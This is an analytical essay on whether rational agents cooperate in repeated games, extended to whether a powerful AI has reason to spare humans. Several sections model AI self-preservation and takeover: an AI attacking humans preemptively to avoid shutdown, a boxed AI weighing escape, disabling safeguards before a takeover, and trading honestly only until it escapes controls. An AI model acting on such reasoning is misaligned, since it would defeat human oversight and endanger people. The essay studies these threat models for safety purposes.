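In one kind of repeated game, reasoning does seem to select a single outcome, defection. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, and a point is worth the same in every round. Each player earns 30 points if both cooperate throughout and 10 if both defect throughout.

Both players defect in round 10, as they would in a single encounter, because no rounds follow it. Both can foresee this in round 9, and since nothing they do then can change round 10, they defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1, so each player gets 10.

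Each step of this backward induction needs another layer of knowledge. In round 9 the agent must know that its partner will be rational in round 10. In round 8 it must also know that its partner will know the same about it. Lindgren and Verendel (2013) explain in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if rationality is common knowledge, meaning that these layers continue without limit, backward induction follows in games with a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. In experiments, however, people usually cooperate for much of the game and defect more towards the end.

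The theoretical objection is that backward induction gives an agent no guidance about a partner who has already departed from it. Suppose the agent defects in round 1 and sees its partner cooperate. This could not happen between players with common knowledge of rationality, so one of the assumptions must be false. But the case for defecting in round 2 rests on those same assumptions. The partner may have cooperated by mistake, may be bad at reasoning, or may be offering to cooperate.

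Suppose a partner that meant the offer will cooperate again in round 2 and then for as long as the agent does. An agent that cooperates from round 2 to round 9 and defects in round 10 gets 29 points from those nine rounds. If it keeps defecting, it gets 5 in round 2 and 1 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 13. If the partner was not making an offer and defects from now on, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating once. So the agent should accept if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that the offer is real. A perfectly rational partner that foresees this has a reason to cooperate in round 1, which backward induction was supposed to rule out.

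None of this refutes Aumann's theorem, but it suggests that common knowledge of rationality is fragile, because a single unexpected move destroys it. Lindgren and Verendel built the two responses into simulated populations. Some strategies cooperated twice at the start to win over a defecting partner, and others defected first but cooperated in response to such an attempt. Without these strategies, the population settled on defection when mutations were rare enough, but with them it often cycled endlessly, even though defection from the first round was still the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium.

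### Slight doubt about the partner

A small doubt about a partner can restore cooperation for almost all of a long game. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player, the doubter, assigns probability *q* to its partner being able to play only tit for tat. The partner is in fact rational and selfish. The argument below counts each player's gain over the payoff of 1 per round from mutual defection.

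1. If the partner ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, it gives itself away. Backward induction then applies, and neither player gains anything more.
2. The doubter can always cooperate until its partner defects and defect from then on. With *n* rounds left, this gains 2*n* if the partner really is playing tit for tat and loses at most 1 if it is not, so the doubter expects at least 2*qn* − 1. If it defected in the last round it must first sit through a punishment, which lowers the figure to 2*q*(*n* − 1) − 2.
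3. A rational partner that imitates tit for tat finishes at most 5 points behind the doubter. It can therefore count on at least 2*q*(*n* − 1) − 7.
4. Suppose the doubter has just cooperated and *n* rounds are left. If the partner defects, it gains at most 4 now and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates, it loses at most 1 now and can then count on 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 7. Cooperating is better when 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 8 > 4, which means *n* > 2 + 6/*q*.

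If *q* is 10 percent, the selfish partner behaves exactly like tit for tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If *q* is 1 percent, it does so until 602 remain. Kreps and colleagues also prove that the total number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on *q* but not on the length of the game, so nearly all rounds of a million-round game would be cooperative. These bounds are loose, and in a ten-round game the argument guarantees nothing unless *q* is above 3/4.

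Two selfish agents can behave just as sincere reciprocators would until near the end of the game, even when one of them has no real doubt that its partner is selfish. Suppose this agent knows that its partner is selfish, but the partner is not sure that it knows. The partner still imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving the agent, and the agent pretends to be deceived because it benefits too.

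But only some kinds of doubt single out cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Long-run cooperation and constant defection are then both equilibria. They remark that efficiency might justify the cooperative equilibrium but cannot guarantee it. Similarly, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible, along with every other outcome that the folk theorem allows.

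### Limits on memory and computation

An agent has to know which round is the last to defect in it, and keeping count takes memory. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) uses this to justify cooperation among players who maximize their payoffs, by limiting how complex their strategies can be. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* measures a strategy's complexity by the number of internal states in the smallest simple machine that could play it.

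In the ten-round game, permanent retaliation needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine that cooperates nine times with a cooperative partner and then defects needs ten, because it must be in a different state in every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself and never reach the defection. If no machine may have more than nine states and both players use permanent retaliation, the latest either could first defect is round 9. That brings 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds, so neither player gains by defecting.

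Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, get a similar result with a model in which the game lasts a fixed time and each comparison an agent makes takes one tick of the clock. An agent that stops to check whether the end has come misses a move, and its partner treats the pause as a defection. They prefer this to limiting the number of states an agent can have, because with larger machines cooperation usually depends on the players following a pattern so complicated that it fills their memory, and a single error can wreck it.

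Neyman's limits can be very large if the game is long, so the result doesn't apply only to simple players. It is still an odd basis for claiming that *sufficiently intelligent* agents reciprocate, because it relies on agents being unable to carry out a plan with a higher payoff, and an AI system can easily count the rounds of a ten-round game. The result also allows too many outcomes to single out reciprocity. Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, as the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs under such limits approach the full range in the folk theorem. Constant defection is always available, since it needs only one state.

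### Whether learning can supply the beliefs

So far, the agent's choice has depended mostly on what it expects its partner to do. Perhaps a rational agent could learn the right expectations by watching its partner. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer modelled this kind of learning in 1993. Each player begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies its partner might be using. It updates these as it observes the partner's moves and always chooses what it expects to be best. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior gives some weight to the partner's true strategy, both players eventually predict play accurately and their behaviour comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

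The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Suppose two identical agents each think there is a 50 percent chance that the other plays tit for tat and a 50 percent chance that it always defects. At δ = 0.9, the best plan is to test the other agent by defecting first, because 50 percent is below the threshold of 10/17. Both therefore defect in the first round, conclude that the other always defects, and keep defecting, for a total of 10 each. If both had put the chance of tit for tat at 60 percent, they would have cooperated from the first round and got 30 each.

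The agents who ended up defecting made no mistake in reasoning, and their predictions came true in every round. But they were wrong about how their partner would have responded to cooperation. If one of them had cooperated in the first round, the other would have cooperated in the second. Neither found this out, because neither expected trying cooperation to be worthwhile. Learning corrects an agent's beliefs about what happens, but not necessarily its beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

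The theorem's condition is also hard to meet. The partner's true strategy is its best reply to its own beliefs about the agent, so to give that strategy any weight the agent must already have some idea of what its partner expects. In the example, each agent considered only tit for tat and constant defection, and then adopted a plan that was neither. This did not harm their predictions, because testing happened to produce the same moves as constant defection, and the theorem needs only a weaker condition, that the priors not rule out the actual course of play. In general an agent cannot rely on this coincidence. Lindgren and Verendel calculate that even a ten-round game has about 10³⁰⁸ strategies, and a prior has to give more weight to some of them than to others. Meulemans and colleagues gave their self-predicting agents an oracle to avoid a very similar problem.

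### Selecting by efficiency

If evidence does not settle the matter, an agent might appeal to a principle. The most natural one is efficiency, which means rejecting any equilibrium if another would make both players better off. This rules out permanent defection, since both prefer 30 to 10, but not the unfair deal that gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5, because no alternative is better for both.

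Rationality alone does not require an agent to choose an efficient equilibrium. The agent controls only its own strategy, and playing its part in the efficient equilibrium is best only if it expects its partner to do the same. The argument therefore needs a further premise about the partner, that each agent expects the other to look for efficiency.

Talking beforehand is of limited help, because an agent that intends to defect forever would also promise to cooperate. It gets 14 if its partner plays tit for tat but only 10 if its partner defects. The promise is therefore credible only if the partner already had some reason to believe it.

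An agent with no idea which equilibrium to expect could instead give each possible strategy an equal chance, but the recommendation then depends on how it divides up the possibilities. If it considers only tit for tat and constant defection, playing tit for tat is worth 19.5 and defecting 12, which favors reciprocity. If it adds unconditional cooperation to the list, tit for tat is worth 23, constant defection 24.7 and testing 29.2. The definition of a rational agent doesn't specify how to divide up the possibilities.

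### Selecting by symmetry

Symmetry would exclude the unequal outcomes that efficiency allows. If the players are in identical positions, neither has a better claim to the payoff of 4, and without some earlier event to distinguish them, they have no way to agree on who should get it. Symmetry alone doesn't exclude permanent defection, which treats both players alike, but symmetry and efficiency together leave only mutual cooperation in our game.

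This is the best case for selecting cooperation by reasoning, and I think many people who find the general claim plausible are thinking of something like it.

The argument still depends on two premises that do not follow from rationality. The first is that there is a single correct answer for players in the same position, which Hofstadter also assumed and which is the point in dispute. The second is that the players see their positions as identical. A player that has more power or can commit first has a reason to describe the game differently.

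Efficiency and symmetry also select an outcome without selecting the strategy that produces it. Tit for tat, permanent retaliation and contrite tit for tat all produce unbroken cooperation when played against themselves. Two agents could therefore agree on the outcome and still disagree about how to treat a partner that defects by mistake.

### Selecting by evolutionary success

A third possibility is to favour the strategies that spread when successful players leave more copies of themselves. Extortion does poorly on this test because extortioners get only 1 from each other. An unconditional cooperator among them gets 1.91, so it multiplies. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless they can recognise each other and so avoid fighting each other. *The Evolution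 of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that win-stay, lose-shift prevails over extortioners if the population is large enough.

Generous strategies often replace extortionate ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near strategies that reward cooperation and forgive some defections. This is good evidence that forgiving reciprocity can do well without anyone designing it.

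But the results depend on the conditions. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) argues that cooperation did so well in Axelrod's best-known simulation because the limited set of strategies left no equilibrium in which everyone always defects. In Nachbar's own simulations, which restored that equilibrium and had a known last round, cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

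Even where generosity wins in a population, it may not be the best choice for an individual rational agent. If this kind of selection produced the agent's likely partners, the agent can better predict how they will behave, but its best reply depends on their strategy. It should cooperate with a partner that plays generous tit for tat, provided the partner does not forgive too often. If the population has drifted all the way to unconditional cooperation, the agent should defect.

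## Whether a powerful agent has reason to reciprocate with a weak one

Two equally powerful agents can choose among many stable arrangements, but a much more powerful agent may not need one, since a partner without leverage gives it no reason to behave well. Some writers reply that humans would keep more leverage over advanced AI than this suggests. Others think a powerful agent would have reason to treat humans well even if humans had no leverage.

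### Trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that the law treats AI systems as property. The company that owns a system may switch it off, retrain it or delete it, and has reason to do so if the system's goals differ even partly from the company's, because a better-behaved replacement would be worth more. A capable system would foresee this and have reason to attack first. Since governments would side with the owner, the system would have to attack humans in general.

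Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and an AI as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack aims to disable the other side permanently, because a lesser attack would invite retaliation. The payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, multiplied by 1,000.

| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
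| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The conflict between humans and the AI is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

One natural remedy is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose humans may still exploit an AI's labour but must leave it 1,500 of the 5,000. The AI then gets more by submitting than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so exploitation and submission form an equilibrium.

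This peace is fragile. For it to hold, the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If attacking an opponent that does not fight back brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The protections also transfer value from humans to the AI, so humans would gain by withdrawing them later. An AI that expects this has reason to attack now. Even leaving the AI alone instead of exploiting it would be dangerous for humans in this model, because the AI would then do best to attack them.

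Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine design. Without a court, each exchange is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because either side gains by taking the other's part without delivering its own. Both sides get 3 if they deliver and 1 if they cheat, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court makes a lone cheater pay damages that leave both sides with 2, each does better by delivering, whatever the other does.

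An exchange earns each side only 3 but can be repeated, whereas an attack earns the attacker 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001.

That comparison ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein remark that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needs more exchanges to come out ahead, but this is true only of a very patient agent. Even an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 30. How patient the agent must be depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing a payoff a year away at about 80 percent of the same payoff today, which does not take much patience. If they trade once a year, hardly any agent would be patient enough.

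In the model, an attack is also worth 5,000 in total no matter when it happens. An AI that had traded for years would presumably keep its earnings after attacking, and by then the humans would have more for it to take.

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein accept this and suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous, when humans have to give something up to do so and therefore show that they mean it.

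Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The groups in these studies could not easily replace one another, so the findings are weak evidence about how an agent would treat partners it could replace with machines.

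### How long trade could last

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems of "moderate power", which they define as roughly human-level capability with wide margins on either side. Humans can control weaker systems without granting them rights. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans, in which case granting it rights would make no difference.

They think the middle range could last a long time because of comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need a full hour and charge $300. Doing it herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because this would free its computing power for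 finding primes.

Whether a powerful AI has reason to hire humans depends on what it is short of. An AI short of specialised chips could gain by hiring people, who do not need those chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

The argument from comparative advantage also depends on both sides keeping what they own. The lawyer can hire the accountant or do the work herself, but she can't take over the accountant's office and fill it with faster machines. An AI might be able to take over what humans own. The relevant comparison is then between what it earns by trading with humans and what it could earn from their land, energy and materials once they are gone. The second figure is P′ in the earlier leverage calculation, and comparative advantage doesn't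 keep it below 3.

The cost of fighting gives humans a different kind of leverage. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40 percent from a war and should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. We can extend the example to unequal sides. If the AI wins with probability *w* and the war destroys a share *d* of everything, the AI expects *w*(1 − *d*) from fighting, so the most that humans can keep in a peaceful division is

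1 − *w*(1 − *d*).

With *d* at 20 percent, this is 60 percent when the sides are evenly matched and 24 percent when the AI is 95 percent sure to win. Humans who are certain to lose could still keep 20 percent, because the AI would lose that much by defeating them. Salib and Goldstein suggest building on this, for instance with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI took over. The AI would have a good reason to disable such a system before trying to take over.

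Trade could end the balance of power it depends on, since an AI with property can buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such an AI to improve itself without human oversight and require it to disclose how it uses its computing power, with severe penalties for violations. But an AI that expects to eventually escape these controls has good reason to trade honestly until then, as does any agent that knows when its partner will lose its leverage.

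### A ruler's interest in productive subjects

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is already too strong for a legal system to contain. The ASI wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. Humans produce the zinc, and the ASI can either buy it or steal it.

If humans can still punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the ASI trades. Thompson then removes the threat of punishment and weakens the human position step by step.

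**Competition.** Humans can't punish the local ASI, but they can move some of their production to the territory of a rival that steals less. The local ASI therefore has a reason to "skim", or take little enough that people stay.

In a monopoly, a single ASI rules everyone, and nobody can leave. The ASI may still get more in the long run by taxing people than by taking everything they have, because people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, whose "encompassing interest" in a country's output gives them a reason not to ruin it.

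Suppose the ASI can either take everything, getting 5 at once and then 1 per round from a ruined population, or tax and get 3 per round. An agent whose partner retaliates permanently faces the same payoffs, so taxing is at least as good whenever the discount factor δ is 1/2 or more. Here the fall in output replaces the partner's punishment as the deterrent. The same calculation applies under competition, where income falls because people leave.

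An ASI that gets only one chance to take anything has no reason to hold back for the sake of future output. Drawing on Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa, Thompson suggests that humans could produce only enough to live on. The ASI would then have no zinc to steal and would have to pay in advance for any it wanted. If trade is worth 3 to the ASI and ignoring humans is worth 1, it will pay as long as it values zinc delivered later at least a third as much as zinc delivered now.

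| Case | Result if the ASI is patient | Result if it is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | It skims, and humans stay | It takes everything once, and those who flee lose less to a rival |
| Monopoly | It taxes humans indefinitely | It takes everything, round after round |
| No long-term stake | It pays in advance, and humans get their highest payoff | It ignores humans, who live at subsistence |

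In Thompson's model, human welfare gets worse from case to case up to the monopoly, where people lose their last means of escape. In the final case, humans face a patient ASI with no long-term stake in them and get their best possible payoff, which contradicts Thompson's description of welfare as getting steadily worse.

The reason is that this ASI can only trade with humans, steal from them or ignore them. It cannot threaten to hurt people who refuse to work, or clear them off the land and mine the zinc itself. If it could do either, the humans would lose most of their bargaining power.

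The monopoly case is more plausible but offers less. Thompson acknowledges that taxation in this case is a kind of theft, with nothing given in return, and that the same logic applies to slavery. A patient owner would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses if that raised their output. This is a reason to expect less gratuitous cruelty, but it isn't reciprocity, since the ASI would look after people much as a farmer looks after cattle.

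Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. That patience protects humans from plunder, but it also makes the ASI willing to give up more to replace them. Suppose that, from the next round on, machines could bring the ASI 4 per round instead of the 3 it gets by taxing humans. At δ = 0.9 it would give up as much as 9 for those machines, and at δ = 0.99 it would give up as much as 99.

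Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect of its work, and suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage. But they would still have to own something the ASI wanted and could not simply take.

### The chance of losing

Humans can deter an AI that might lose a fight with them, even if they are of no use to it. Shulman argues that an AI will compare what it expects from conflict with what it expects from cooperation, and this argument depends only on the AI having something to lose.

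*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon on joint work with Shulman, gives the example of an AI in a box. The AI can try to escape, which it thinks has an 80 percent chance of winning it the universe and a 20 percent chance of getting it shut down, or it can cooperate and collect a modest reward. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would try to escape, because the universe is so much larger than the reward. But if each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the one before, it may prefer the reward.

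People often have preferences like this. Salamon cites Posner's question of whether you would prefer a happy ordinary life for certain or a 10 percent chance of a superhuman life lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years. Most people apparently choose the ordinary life.

Let *u* be the value of the reward to the AI as a fraction of the value of the universe, *r* the chance that humans deliver the reward, and *p* the chance that an escape succeeds. If shutdown and a broken promise are both worth nothing, the AI cooperates when

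*ru* > *p*.

If the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning (*p* = 0.8), a reward worth less to it than 0.8 of the universe is never enough, however trustworthy the humans are. If the reward would satisfy the AI almost completely, *u* is close to 1, so the AI cooperates if it thinks humans are more likely to keep their word than it is to win.

The size of *u* depends on the AI's goals. Salamon imagines AIs that each want copies of some genome, up to a maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe could hold all the copies an AI wanted, it would prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 percent chance of everything. If the copies would fill the universe, it would take the gamble. If it wanted vastly more copies than the universe could hold, its best hope might be to discover strange physics that gave access to far greater resources. A small share of the universe might be nearly as good for that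 research as the whole, so this AI might also prefer the guaranteed share.

Shulman suggests that if developers cannot make AI robustly safe, they could at least build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. Humans could also credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as valuable to an AI as successful aggression. Such a commitment is difficult because humans might break their word, or their society might be too unstable to keep a long-term promise. Salamon thinks small promises that humans can keep quickly are more credible.

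The bargain fails once *p* exceeds *r*, whatever humans offer. Even an AI with very modest wants then does better by taking over, because the main threat to its reward is that humans might break their promise. Salamon presents the bargain as an extra safety measure and would not want to count on it.

### Insurance against someone stronger

A supporter of the general claim, writing on the forum LessWrong, offers an argument that doesn't require humans to have any power. However strong an agent is, it may meet a stronger one. Suppose some of these stronger agents follow a rule of treating each agent the way it treated those weaker than itself. Sparing the weak is then a form of insurance, and the agents that follow the rule form an alliance that any agent can join without having met the other members.

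We can work out how much this insurance is worth. Let *m* be the chance that the agent eventually meets something able to destroy it. Let *a* be the chance that the stranger spares it if it has spared the weak, and *b* the chance if it has not. If sparing the weak costs a share *c* of everything the agent has, it pays when

(1 − *c*)(1 − *m* + *ma*) > 1 − *m* + *mb*, or *c* < *m*(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *m* + *ma*).

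Suppose *m* is 10 percent. If every stronger agent follows the rule strictly, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the agent should give up at most a tenth of what it has. If only one in a hundred follows it and the rest destroy whatever they meet, the agent should give up at most about a tenth of one percent. That could still be plenty for humans, who might need only a small part of an AI's territory.

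The most doubtful assumption is that *a* is larger than *b*. Nobody has met these stronger agents, and they might have quite different rules, such as preferring partners that waste nothing on the weak. When an agent gives up very little by reciprocating, even a tiny chance of meeting stronger agents like that can cancel the benefit.

An agent that knew it was the strongest anywhere would have no reason to follow the rule. The next strongest agent, knowing this, could not expect to benefit by following it either, and so on down the ranking, much as a known last round undermines cooperation in every earlier round of a repeated game. The argument therefore works only if every agent is unsure of its rank. Its supporter thinks this is realistic, since the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and nobody knows why we have seen no sign of other civilisations. But if we have seen none because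 intelligent life is extremely rare, an AI could reasonably put *m* close to zero.

The alliance must also survive competition with agents that devote no resources to the weak and may therefore grow faster. The supporter answers that members would keep the weak in small protected areas and put nearly everything else into growth and defence. Members would also need to check how a newcomer had behaved, perhaps millions of years earlier and with no surviving witnesses.

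### A rock marked "cooperate"

Nate Soares argues against the idea that agents who follow logical decision theory would be kind to the weak. He imagines such an agent playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is only a rock labelled "cooperate". The rock's move is fixed whatever the agent does, so the agent defects.

Soares allows for an exception in which an agent does better by cooperating with rocks. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 every time. One that defects against the rocks gets 5 from them and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.4.

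Most opponents might not care how the agent treats rocks. Let *f* be the share of rocks and *g* the share of opponents that insist on kindness to rocks, and suppose the remainder cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. Sparing the rocks still brings 3 every time, while exploiting them brings

5*f* + *g* + 3(1 − *f* − *g*) = 3 + 2*f* − 2*g*.

So an agent gains by sparing the rocks only if *g* is greater than *f*. FairBot and PrudentBot, which both read their opponent's code, don't require the opponent to cooperate with unconditional cooperators, and PrudentBot exploits them.

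Soares would weight the opponents by wealth instead of counting them. Humans who release a powerful AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them are acting like the rock, because their choice does not depend on what the AI will do. If such humans have a claim to half of all the resources the AI could reach, the agents that insist on kindness would have to offer the AI more than that. Soares doubts that there are anywhere near enough such agents, and thinks the way for humans to avoid being exploited is to make their choice depend on what the AI will do.

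Soares and the supporter of insurance disagree partly because they have different amounts in mind. Half the reachable universe is too much to give up for protection against strangers, unless the danger is very likely and giving up that much would avert it. A single star system is only about one part in 10²⁴ of the reachable universe. But Soares points out that a star system could still be turned into a great many paperclips, so an AI that wanted paperclips would need a reason to give it up.

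He does think one such reason is possible. An AI that killed humans might store scans of their brains in case it later met aliens who would pay for them. Those humans would then owe their survival to the aliens' compassion and wealth.

### Norms among agents that never meet

Andrew Critch, who proved that FairBots with limited proof searches cooperate, thinks that agents that can never affect each other would each do better to ask which norms all such agents could agree on than to simulate particular partners and bargain with them. Each agent would then have to reason about what the others conclude about its own conclusions. Critch cites a short theorem, Payor's lemma, to show that such reasoning can come to an end.

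Let *x* be the statement that the agents uphold some norm, and let □ again mean "there is a proof of". Suppose the axioms prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. The proof of *x* takes six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because we can prove line 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because we have just proved line 4.
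6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 3 assumes that the agents are already willing to uphold the norm once their reasoning about it checks out. The lemma shows that such agents can reach agreement without endless simulation. It doesn't give other agents a reason to become willing, and an agent that wants only paperclips may not be.

Critch suspects that many of the shared norms would concern boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, which others should cross only with the consent of those inside. Similarly, another civilisation should get our consent before visiting Earth. Such a norm would protect humans even if they had no leverage. But the strongest agents need it least, so it is unclear why they would agree to it. Critch strongly suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he does not offer them as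 a solution to AI safety.

### If the imbalance were complete

An AI would have no reason to trade with humans, tax them or fear them if it were certain to defeat humanity without losing anything, and if its machines did everything people can do while using fewer resources than people need.

Short of that extreme, these reasons would disappear at different times. Trade and taxation depend on humans remaining useful, so a defenceless population might survive as long as the AI wanted its output. Deterrence might still let people whose work was worthless keep a share of the world, if fighting them was risky or destructive enough.

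Only insurance and shared norms could give a powerful AI a reason to spare humans who were neither useful nor dangerous. Both reasons apply only if there are unseen agents who care how the AI treats the weak.

An AI might also spare humans because it cared about them a little for their own sake. This motive would not be reciprocity, but it would hold however large the imbalance of power, and keeping humans alive might take a negligible part of the AI's resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* warns that a very slight motive might not protect much besides human lives. An AI could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, because preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive.

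## What learning algorithms do when reciprocity is not built in

Reinforcement learning provides the nearest thing to an experimental test of the general claim. A reinforcement learner starts with arbitrary behaviour, tries different moves and gradually favours those that earned it more reward. It is not trained on human writing about fairness or game theory, and it has no evolved dispositions for life in small groups. If such a learner seeks only its own payoff and still ends up reciprocating, the reciprocity must have come from optimisation and the partners it met.

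### Why simple learners defect

Two untrained learners play more or less at random. Suppose each cooperates half the time, whatever its partner did in the last round. In a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner then averages 1.5 per round by always cooperating and 3 by always defecting, so both learn to defect.

A partner that reciprocates a little doesn't change this. If it cooperates with probability *a* after cooperation and *b* after defection, steady cooperation averages 3*a* and steady defection averages 1 + 4*b*. With *a* at 60 percent and *b* at 40 percent, steady cooperation averages 1.8 and steady defection 2.6. Even if the partner always returns cooperation, it must answer more than half of defections with defection before steady cooperation scores higher.

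Learners rarely come to reciprocate. By the time one of them tries a rule like tit for tat, the other is probably defecting nearly all the time, and tit for tat then scores slightly lower than constant defection. Each learner benefits from reciprocating only once the other does, so neither has an incentive to start.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that in several studies, learning agents frequently settled on a non-cooperative outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learning process causes this, not the incentives. Mutual cooperation is stable for patient players, but learners usually move away from it when each makes small improvements to its own payoff.

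### An exception

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that two simple learners that begin by always defecting can learn to cooperate. Each is a Q-learner, which keeps a table estimating how much each move is worth in each situation and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. Here the situation is what both players did in the last round. The two players share one table, and the designers set some of its starting estimates too high.

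1. As they defect, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true, low value.
2. It eventually drops below the optimistic estimate for cooperating in that situation, so both try cooperating and get 3 each.
3. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes until that estimate falls too.
4. They then keep cooperating. The result is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move last time.

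Because the players share a table, both switch to cooperating in the same round. This avoids the usual obstacle, which is that one player has to cooperate first and lose a point. Bertrand and colleagues' proof depends on the shared table, although they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time.

The result requires optimistic starting estimates, little random experimentation and suitable payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable among these learners only if δ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that fraction is 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough. Tit for tat is not a stable outcome of this learning process for any payoffs.

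Cooperation between learners is not always welcome, since it can amount to collusion. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence that pricing algorithms raised profit margins at German petrol stations only when several competitors used them.

### Learning about the partner's learning

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). An ordinary learner estimates how changing its strategy would affect its payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA agent also accounts for how the change would affect what its partner learns next. It can therefore detect a benefit of retaliation that ordinary learners miss. Retaliation makes defection less rewarding for the partner, so the partner's next update moves it towards cooperation.

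*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit for tat, since ordinarily trained agents had kept defecting. A 2022 follow-up, M-FOS, similarly shaped the partner's learning, but without an explicit model of the partner.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) explain that the LOLA family makes rigid assumptions about how the partner learns, which become inconsistent if the partner also takes its opponent's learning into account. Other methods avoid this by dividing agents into naive learners, which update quickly, and slower ones that learn to influence them. Weis and colleagues wanted to know whether cooperation could emerge without either the rigid assumptions or the division.

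### Training among varied partners

The learners are small neural networks that play 100 rounds with the same partner and take in the whole history of the game so far. A network's weights change only between games, but it can also adapt during a game by responding to its partner's earlier moves.

Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against a random strategy, without being told which kind of partner it has. A random strategy consists of five randomly chosen probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

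The payoffs are 2 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. They favor reciprocity slightly more than the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, because tit for tat deters cheating once δ reaches 1/2 instead of 2/3. But only about 7 percent of the random strategies reciprocate enough to make steady cooperation more profitable than steady defection in a long game.

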